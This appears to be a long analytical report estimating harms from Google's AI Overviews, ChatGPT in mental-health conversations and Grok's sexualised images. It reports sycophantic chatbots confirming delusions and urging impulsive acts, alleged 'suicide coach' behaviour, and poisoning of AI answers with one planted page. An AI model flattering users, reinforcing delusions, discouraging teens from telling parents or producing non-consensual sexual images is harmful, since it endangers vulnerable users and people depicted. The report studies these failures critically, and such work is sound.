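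Other AI search products have done worse in earlier tests. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several chatbots with web access, in which 50% to 90% of statements were not fully supported by their sources. They also cite an audit in which ChatGPT's search feature gave confident but wrong attributions in most of the cases tested.

An unsupported answer can still be true. The problem for the reader is that following the links will not show whether it is.

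### Rebuilding the headline figure

News coverage focused on a much bigger number, with TechSpot reporting that people could be seeing more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Google (2025) says it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is about 571 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million. This calculation rounds the error rate up from 9% to 10% and, more importantly, assumes that every search produces an Overview.

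In *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, Chandler (2026) assumed that half of searches show an AI Overview and that 9% of these overviews are wrong. At that rate, Google would produce 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour.

The best measurement of the share of Google searches that trigger an AI Overview is 42%. It comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), which used a browser extension to record 70,132 searches by 770 Americans over two weeks each in January and February 2026. The participants were paid volunteers using desktop computers, so the share may differ on phones and in other countries. Two industry estimates from July are close, however. *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) gives 43% from the analytics company Similarweb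 and 48% from its competitor Semrush.

The share of searches that return an AI Overview changes quickly, and Pew Research Center put it at only 18% in March 2025. It also depends on what people type. Xu and colleagues got an Overview for 13.7% of their trending searches, about half of which were about sport, but for 64.7% of the trending searches phrased as questions.

| Assumptions, with 571 million searches an hour | Wrong answers per hour |
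|---|---|
| Every search shows an Overview, 10% are wrong | 57 million |
| 50% show an Overview, 9% are wrong | 26 million |
| 42% show an Overview, 9% are wrong | 22 million |
| 42% show an Overview, 1% are wrong (invented error rate) | 2.4 million |

Google's figure for the number of searches is probably too low because it dates from May 2025. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), the chief executive of Google's parent company said in October that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

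If Overviews give 22 million wrong answers an hour, the average user sees about 76 a year, or roughly three a fortnight. These failures are far more common than those of the invented chatbot, which hurt one user in a million each week, but it is uncertain how many of the wrong answers matter.

### Does the 9% apply to ordinary searches?

SimpleQA's questions are harder than they sound. Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that a question was included only if it had a single indisputable answer and had caused one of OpenAI's older models to make something up. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that choosing questions this way raises the failure rate.

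Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that its questions do not resemble real searches, and that Oumi had used one AI to grade another. Maarten Sap, who researches language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection about real searches was "somewhat valid" but that outside tests were still needed to avoid conflicts of interest.

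Google prefers its own corrected version of the benchmark, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. Three points would be a third of a 9% error rate, so this defence is weaker than it seems. Google has not published an independently verified accuracy figure for Overviews, so nobody outside the company can say what the error rate is on ordinary searches.

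The true rate could also be higher than 9%, because Oumi didn't count mistakes in the extra facts that an Overview added to its answer. Short factual questions also don't test whether advice leaves out something important. But the rate may have fallen, since Google has released newer models since February and accuracy rose by six points between Oumi's two tests.

A bigger gap is that Oumi, as The Decoder notes, did not examine whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results, which also contain errors. Sometimes they would have. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the Overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but a newspaper headline about it appeared just below.

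Studies of the sources that AI Overviews cite give mixed results. Xu and colleagues rated websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But the top three links, which people are most likely to click, scored slightly higher than the Overviews' sources. Neither comparison measures what readers would believe.

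Agarwal and Sen came closer to a baseline by hiding Overviews from a randomly chosen group of participants for two weeks. Almost nobody noticed, and the group rated the quality of their results and the ease of finding information about the same as people who still saw Overviews. That counts against the claim that Overviews bring large benefits, although people cannot report errors they never noticed. A similar experiment that tested what participants had learned would be more informative.

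### From a wrong answer to a harmed person

Most wrong answers hurt nobody. One Overview in Oumi's test gave the year Bob Marley's home became a museum as 1987 instead of 1986, an error that is unlikely to injure anyone. A wrong answer causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, and the action is dangerous. The harm counts as excess only if the person would probably have done better without the Overview.

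Few people check an Overview's answer. In Pew research from 2025 that Chandler cites, people who saw an Overview clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. Agarwal and Sen's experiment shows that Overviews cause much of this difference. On searches that triggered an Overview, participants who could see it clicked through to websites 38% less often than participants who had it hidden.

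But people were not careful readers before AI Overviews either. Even with the Overview hidden, 54% of those searches ended without a click on any website, so many people must already have been relying on the snippets of text under each link or giving up.

The wording of an answer also affects whether people check it. In one of Sap's experiments, participants saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a response. Nearly 90% relied on the response when those words expressed certainty, and about 90% chose to look up the answer when the words expressed doubt. A small disclaimer under a confident Overview is therefore unlikely to make many people check it.

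Wrong answers could most easily hurt someone when the questions are about health. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an Overview for 96% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a test in which physicians specified what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. For 2,065 of the Overviews, the physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those Overviews made such a claim. One claim on the physicians' lists was that blood tests every two weeks are enough for a drug that can become toxic within days.

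Omissions were more common than false statements and accounted for 89% of the points that the Overviews lost for accuracy. The Overviews did better when the question described a possible emergency. They recommended care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 such cases and failed to do so in about 21.

The 22.2% figure covers only questions for which a physician had anticipated a particular mistake, so it is not the error rate for all health searches. Many HealthBench questions are also longer than a normal search, although the main findings held for shorter ones. An AI model did the grading, but it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. A larger limitation is that Agnoli and colleagues did not grade the advice in ordinary search results. They compared only the quality of the sources, and found the Overviews' sources slightly worse than the top five ordinary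 results on four of six measures, a difference too small to show that the advice was worse.

The Guardian's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm with misleading health advice* (2026) reported that Overviews gave misleading information about liver blood tests, which could lead patients to skip follow-up care. Google removed those Overviews after hearing of the problem. The report is good evidence of a hazard, but it does not identify a patient who was harmed.

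The headline number is a poor measure of harm without a figure for how often a wrong answer hurts someone. At 22 million an hour, AI Overviews would give about 190 billion wrong answers a year. That would mean 190,000 injuries a year if one in a million wrong answers injured somebody, but only 190 if one in a billion did. Nobody has evidence to show which rate is closer to the truth, or how many of those people an ordinary website would have misled anyway.

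Some failures occur independently from one search to the next. Google may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly a few seconds later, and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI answers vary more between repeated searches than ordinary results do. But someone manipulating the answers can mislead everyone who asks about a subject by publishing one false page. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship he had made up. A day later, Google named him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating.

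Criminals may have used the same weakness. In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported on an FBI case against an Oregon man and his partner, who allegedly cheated dozens of women out of $1.3 million. According to the FBI, the man used manipulated Overviews to convince women that he played in the NFL. If the allegations are true, the women are real victims, but romance scams are older than Overviews, and it is unclear how many of these women would have believed him without the Overviews.

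Wrong answers can also harm the people they describe. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) discusses how true facts about different people or companies can be merged into one false account. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false Overview answers (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). By October, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech. Liability gives Google a reason to fix errors that most users never notice and so never complain about.

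Researchers have counted wrong answers and potentially dangerous advice in Google's AI Overviews, but nobody has measured how many people were hurt or how many would have been hurt without the Overviews. A regulator has enough evidence to ask Google for its error rates, especially on health. People have little reason to worry when checking a museum's opening year, but they should not rely on an Overview alone when deciding whether to change a medicine.

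## ChatGPT and users in mental distress

Some people talk to chatbots about loneliness, failing relationships or thoughts of suicide, in conversations that can run to hundreds of messages. As many as 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21 do, according to data from the research organisation RAND cited by the University of Michigan's Depression Center. The ages of 18 to 21 are also the peak years for the onset of *psychosis*, in which a person loses touch with reality, often through hallucinations or delusions.

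### How many users show signs of crisis

The main figures on distressed users come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania (abnormally high mood and energy), and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot.

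ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million for later that year. The table applies OpenAI's October rates to both totals.

| Signs in a given week | Share of users | People, at 500 million users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |
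| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |

If new users resembled existing ones, every additional 100 million would add 150,000 people to the first row. One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once.

OpenAI calls these estimates initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It faces a problem familiar from screening for rare diseases, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 300 in every million users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's software caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other users. It would flag 240 people correctly and 500 wrongly. Those 740 people would be about 0.07% of the million, but two-thirds of them would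 be false alarms. The estimates could also be too low, since software can't detect distress that users don't reveal in their messages.

### How common suicidal thoughts are without ChatGPT

OpenAI's figures count people who expressed distress to ChatGPT, whatever had caused it and however the chatbot replied, so they do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Crisis lines also receive many calls from suicidal people, and the number of those calls is not evidence that using the telephone made the callers suicidal.

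A baseline would show whether ChatGPT's users are in worse mental health than other people. The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health estimated that about 5% of American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023, and that about 1.4% made a plan. These figures cover a year, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers a week, so they can't be compared directly. OpenAI's yearly figure would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of planning every week, and 7.8% if they were different users each week. The survey's 1.4% falls between these extremes.

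The two figures would match if people who made a plan spent five or six weeks of the year in that state, which is plausible but only an assumption. The survey also covers American adults who answered questions about suicide, while OpenAI's estimate covers users worldwide, including teenagers, who raised the subject themselves. The comparison doesn't suggest that ChatGPT's users are unusually suicidal, but it is too crude to rule that out.

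The global suicide rate provides another baseline. Suicide kills between 720,000 and 800,000 people a year, according to Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. At that rate, in a group of 800 million people, at least 70,000 would die by suicide each year, or roughly 1,400 a week. ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of humanity, but there are so many of them that some will die by suicide soon after using it even if it has no effect on anyone. A death that follows a conversation with ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed to it, and what the chatbot wrote matters much more.

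### Why OpenAI's test scores do not give a failure rate

OpenAI also used grading software to test how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the software scored an updated version of GPT-5 as meeting the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released that August. On conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%.

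OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. So we cannot multiply the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million people and conclude that ChatGPT mishandles 108,000 suicidal users a week.

A failed test also doesn't mean that a user was harmed. OpenAI graded each response against several conditions, so a response could fail because it was dangerous or merely incomplete. Even clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

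It would be useful to know how often ChatGPT responds badly in ordinary conversations about suicide. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards had cut this rate by 65%, but did not say what it had been before. A 65% cut could have taken the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response a week, that would leave 42,000 bad responses a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a much higher rate, 33%, for American users in 2025, though their inputs were rough.

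### The flattering update of April 2025

The arithmetic so far has treated each bad response as a separate accident, but in April 2025 an OpenAI update changed ChatGPT's manner for its users all at once. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

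The fault came from training. OpenAI improves a model by scoring its responses on several measures and adjusting it to produce more high-scoring responses. For this update, the company added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

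OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI gave the model new instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

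This is a very clear example of a correlated failure. Some human counsellors flatter their clients, but thousands of them will not all start on the same day. The correction also spread far faster than anyone could retrain counsellors.

Nobody knows how much harm the update did in those few days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, but OpenAI did not say how many used the altered model or how many acted on its responses. Because the update reached users almost simultaneously, an outside researcher would struggle to find a similar group who had kept the old version. OpenAI could compare conversations from before, during and after the update. In its published review, it described the model's behaviour and the mistakes in testing but did not estimate injuries.

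### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

Flattery continued after that update, and other chatbots flatter users too. Sharma and colleagues looked for the effects of flattery in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small version of Claude first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger version then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, moral judgements or actions. The potential to distort beliefs about reality was severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information.

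Severe potential of this kind appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. They chose 100 million as a cautious round number, given the size of ChatGPT's audience. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. On the same chatbot, that would be 300,000 conversations a day.

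In the worst conversations, the chatbot's tendency to agree with users was a bigger problem than its tendency to make things up. A user would describe a suspicion, such as being followed by relatives or the government, and ask whether it was crazy. Claude would emphatically confirm the suspicion, and the user would return with a larger version. Claude told other users that they were prophets or divine beings. Most of these conversations escalated, and few users checked whether the claims were true.

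The 76,000 figure holds only if other chatbots have the same rate as Claude. About 40% of Claude's use was for software development, where fewer than 1% of conversations showed moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the share was about 8%. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice might therefore have a much higher rate than Claude, unless its design made it less likely to agree with users.

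The AI's ratings are also uncertain. In a check against human judgement, over 95% of them fell within one level of a person's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that the AI rated severe and a person rated moderate would pass. The 0.076% figure depends on the boundary between those two levels.

Sharma and colleagues searched separately for signs that distortion had actually occurred, rather than just the potential for it, such as a user adopting a false belief and acting on it. They found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users had cut off relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or filed documents, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In another 0.018%, people had taken actions that seemed at odds with their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had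 drafted, often to a partner or relative.

The 0.048% figure includes conversations with only moderate potential for distortion, so dividing it by 0.076% to get 63% does not give the share of severe cases that led to real distortion. The researchers consider 0.048% a lower bound, since few people come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. But there is no baseline to compare it with, and a friend, an online forum or a fortune-teller might have encouraged some of the same beliefs. The researchers also could not follow anyone outside a single conversation.

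The study also helps explain why thumbs-up ratings misled OpenAI. Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This was true even when the conversation showed that the user had adopted a false belief, though ratings fell well below average when users had acted and regretted it. A company that trains on ratings given during a conversation will miss much of the damage, because people may not recognise it until later, if ever.

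### Patients whose records mention chatbots

Medical records give more direct evidence of harm than conversations do. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, 126 patients had notes that mentioned chatbots. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of these patients, most often by worsening their delusions (11 patients).

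Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, an American hospital system. Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022, they found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their symptoms. That is 0.013%, or about one in 7,700. ChatGPT was named in 15 of the cases.

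The Vanderbilt researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had set off new symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. But 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among patients who had used AI harmlessly. This may be because people are most susceptible while an illness is developing, or because doctors ask more about a patient's recent life when the illness is new.

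Bergson and colleagues are wrong to say that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, because the figures measure different things. Their figure is the share of a hospital's mental health patients with a recorded problem over more than three years. OpenAI's figures are the shares of all users (0.07%) and all messages (0.01%) that showed possible signs of illness in a given week, whether or not ChatGPT made anything worse.

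Both hospital studies probably missed cases, since they could find only those in which a patient mentioned a chatbot and a doctor wrote it down. Østergaard, quoted in Aarhus University's *New research*, calls the Danish cases the tip of the iceberg. He also thinks part of the rise in such notes comes from doctors' growing awareness. In the Vanderbilt study, 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The model's flattery may have contributed, but far more people were also using chatbots by then.

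Neither study can show that a chatbot caused an illness. A person who is becoming paranoid may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the paranoia, and the illness might have followed the same course without the chatbot. Several causes are often present at once. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, doctors thought the chatbot had influenced the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, but did not consider it the primary cause. The term "AI psychosis" makes the link sound more settled than it is. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the field, notes that the term is a description and not an established diagnosis.

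There is still good reason to take the link seriously, though this harm is only partly visible so far. Psychiatrists describe patients whose delusions grew as a chatbot agreed with them, and the study of Claude found the same pattern in conversations that no psychiatrist had selected. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and the chatbot's sycophancy reinforce each other, though they call this mechanism provisional.

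### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Court cases can reveal what a chatbot wrote, which hospital records rarely contain, but their claims are allegations until a court has tested them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had become their son's "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from his family, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

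OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

Both sides could be right about parts of the record. A chatbot might recommend help 100 times and still write something dangerous. Someone with earlier suicidal thoughts is more likely to have come to harm anyway, but a bad response also matters most for such a person. The court has to decide what difference ChatGPT made, and it can't do that by counting referrals.

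Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reported that seven more suits in November 2025 alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological injuries, and that OpenAI had rushed the release of GPT-4o with limited safety testing. By December 2026 a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Like the totals in incident databases, this number is a poor measure of how common the harm is, because most people who suffer an injury never sue and some who sue may be wrong about the cause.

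In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, on similar grounds. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had told the chatbot, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied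 to adults* (Levy, 2026).

The states coordinated their eight suits, share lawyers, and filed complaints with long identical passages, so the suits do not amount to eight separate investigations. A victory for the states might not settle the question of causation. They are suing largely under consumer protection laws, so they may be able to win by proving that OpenAI misled the public about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

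OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", but conceded that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It points to parental controls, reminders to take breaks, and a version for teenagers introduced in August 2026, and it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The company told Levy that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it to learn, find information or get things done. These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but a small number could still be spending hours a day confiding in ChatGPT, and the lawsuits concern such teenagers.

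### Evidence that chatbots help

If chatbots disappeared, many distressed people would have nobody to talk to. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that even in rich countries, fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, and waits average more than three months. Some of the Danish patients used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and their doctors' notes suggest this may have helped them.

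Kuta and colleagues tested whether talking to ChatGPT helps by randomly assigning 147 adults to ChatGPT, a purpose-built therapy chatbot, or no treatment. The ChatGPT group agreed to talk to it three times a week for three weeks about whatever was bothering them. Their scores on a standard depression questionnaire improved more than those of the untreated group, by a little under half a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the complaints about flattery.

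That is encouraging but weak evidence. ChatGPT made no clear difference to anxiety, well-being, or a second measure of depression. With four outcomes, one could have appeared to improve by chance, and the result would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if the researchers had corrected for this. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting to feel better. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study of another product, also found that symptoms of depression and anxiety fell during use, but people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway.

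Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, while the Danish and American records covered only patients who were receiving it. The two kinds of study don't contradict each other, because a chatbot could relieve mild sadness in many people while worsening delusions in a few.

Østergaard thinks there is already enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and to regulate the companies. His advice to patients is sensible even without proof of causation, because a psychotic episode can do far more damage than giving up a chatbot. The case for wider alarm is weaker. Most ChatGPT users show none of the signs that OpenAI counted, and even among those who show some, nobody has established whether the chatbot hurts more people than it helps.

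## Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a rival to ChatGPT, harmed people who had never used it, whereas ChatGPT's bad advice mainly puts its own users at risk, and they can stop using it. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok. xAI also owned the social network X (formerly Twitter) and gave Grok a public account there. Anyone on X can tag that account in a reply, and Grok answers publicly in the same thread.

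On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly. Some of the photographs were of children. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds over nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

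After a worldwide outcry, X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced technical restrictions to stop Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Neither measure covered Grok's separate app and website.

### From four steps to one

Software for making fake nude images of real people had existed for years. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps this used to take: find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph and upload it, generate the image in private, and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single reply tagging Grok does all of this, because the photograph is usually there already and Grok's answer is a public post. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 95% of the posts tagging Grok were replies to other people's posts.

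Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Even if only one in ten of the sexualised images that The New York Times attributes to Grok was abusive, Grok would have posted 180,000 abusive images in nine days. The comparison is loose because videos take more work to make than still images. Still, how easy the fakes were to make seems to have mattered far more here than it did for the election deepfakes of 2024.

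Some of Grok's users would have made such images with other tools anyway, so those images are not an effect of Grok's deployment. Nobody has measured how many there were, but the jump in volume within days suggests that most people making them were not already doing so elsewhere.

### The two main estimates

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it says Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual images, then checked a selection by hand.

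| Estimate | What it counted | Share of Grok's images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | About 3 million |
| CCDH, 11 days | Sexualised images that appeared to show children | 0.5% | About 23,000 |
| New York Times, 9 days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |

The two totals are closer than they look, because CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days. Its figure for women alone was almost 2 million, according to The Independent. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier report about X, and a court dismissed the case. Given that dispute, the similar number from a newspaper using a different method is useful corroboration.

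Estimates depend heavily on how "sexualised" is defined. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual pose or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. An ordinary beach photograph of someone in swimwear would count even if Grok had changed only the sky. The New York Times used an AI model to decide which images were sexualised and described its result as conservative.

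In a random sample of 20,000, chance shifts CCDH's 65% by less than one percentage point in either direction. Misclassification could matter more, especially for the images of children. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other images, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. CCDH's manual review should have removed some errors, but age is hard to judge from a picture. Chance alone gives the estimate of about 23,000 images of children a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the estimate as a minimum. Some images that met CCDH's broad definition also might not meet a legal one.

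Neither estimate measures how many of the people pictured had consented. CCDH did not examine users' prompts, so its total includes invented people generated from text alone and any pictures that users requested of themselves. Other evidence suggests that consent was uncommon. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Fontana and colleagues later confirmed 1,526 cases in which a user had asked Grok for an intimate image of a real person and received one. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of those cases.

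This harm is visible, with identified victims and a very large number of images measured, but its exact size is uncertain. Nobody has counted the victims, and their number can't be worked out from the number of images, because one woman could appear in hundreds of images and one image could show several people. Most evidence on how badly victims suffer predates Grok. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about sexual images that others had made or shared without consent, in which researchers found lasting isolation and damaged relationships as well as immediate distress.

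### Victims who never used Grok

About 81% of the people targeted in the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed were feminine-presenting. Many were celebrities or online personalities, but the researchers' AI model classed 23% as private individuals. The 23% figure is rough, because the model put people in the right category only about half the time, and the researchers think it is probably too low.

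Avoiding Grok does not protect people from being shown in sexual images made with it, and avoiding X may not either. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over such images. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that, according to their lawsuit, the abusers used yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of the teenagers.

Unlike independent failures, this kind of abuse becomes a bigger risk to each person as the number of users grows, because every new user is another possible abuser. If one user in 10,000 made an abusive image of a stranger each week, a million users would produce 100 images a week and 100 million would produce 10,000. The population they choose from stays the same size, so the average person's risk rises a hundredfold. Wider use can therefore justify more personal fear as well as more public concern, particularly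 among women.

Victims also have trouble getting images removed. In a 2024 experiment that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported intimate images to X as non-consensual, and X removed none within three weeks. When they reported images as copyright violations instead, X removed them quickly. Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH found in its sample were still on X on 15 January.

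### Are the users to blame?

In early January, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company has since sued at least three users. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that the first was a South Carolina man whom the company accused of generating child sexual abuse material. In each case, someone chose to ask for the image, which most people with access to Grok did not do.

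A fairly small group was also responsible for much of the abuse. In the Fontana study, 839 users accounted for all 1,526 confirmed cases. The 170 repeat offenders accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users for 20%. *Grok'd*, from the Centre for Information Resilience, also found that prolific posters were behind a substantial share of the images, and it found full or partial location data for 20 of the worst offenders. Prosecuting such people could do some good.

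Users' intentions were not the whole explanation, because restricting the feature made a clear difference. About half of the images that AI Forensics sampled between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. In a follow-up, AI Forensics found that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, too soon for users' intentions to have changed much. Grok was also posting far fewer images, so the number showing people in minimal clothing must have fallen by even more than the share.

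This was not a controlled experiment, so the drop may partly reflect fading novelty, or users frightened away by the outcry and threats of prosecution. Most of the drop also came before the restrictions of 14 January could have had much effect, so the paywall, or safeguards that X had not announced, probably contributed more. Some users may have moved to Grok's app and website, where AI Forensics found that they could make far more explicit images. The fall on X still mattered, because an image made there appears in public at once, often under the victim's own post.

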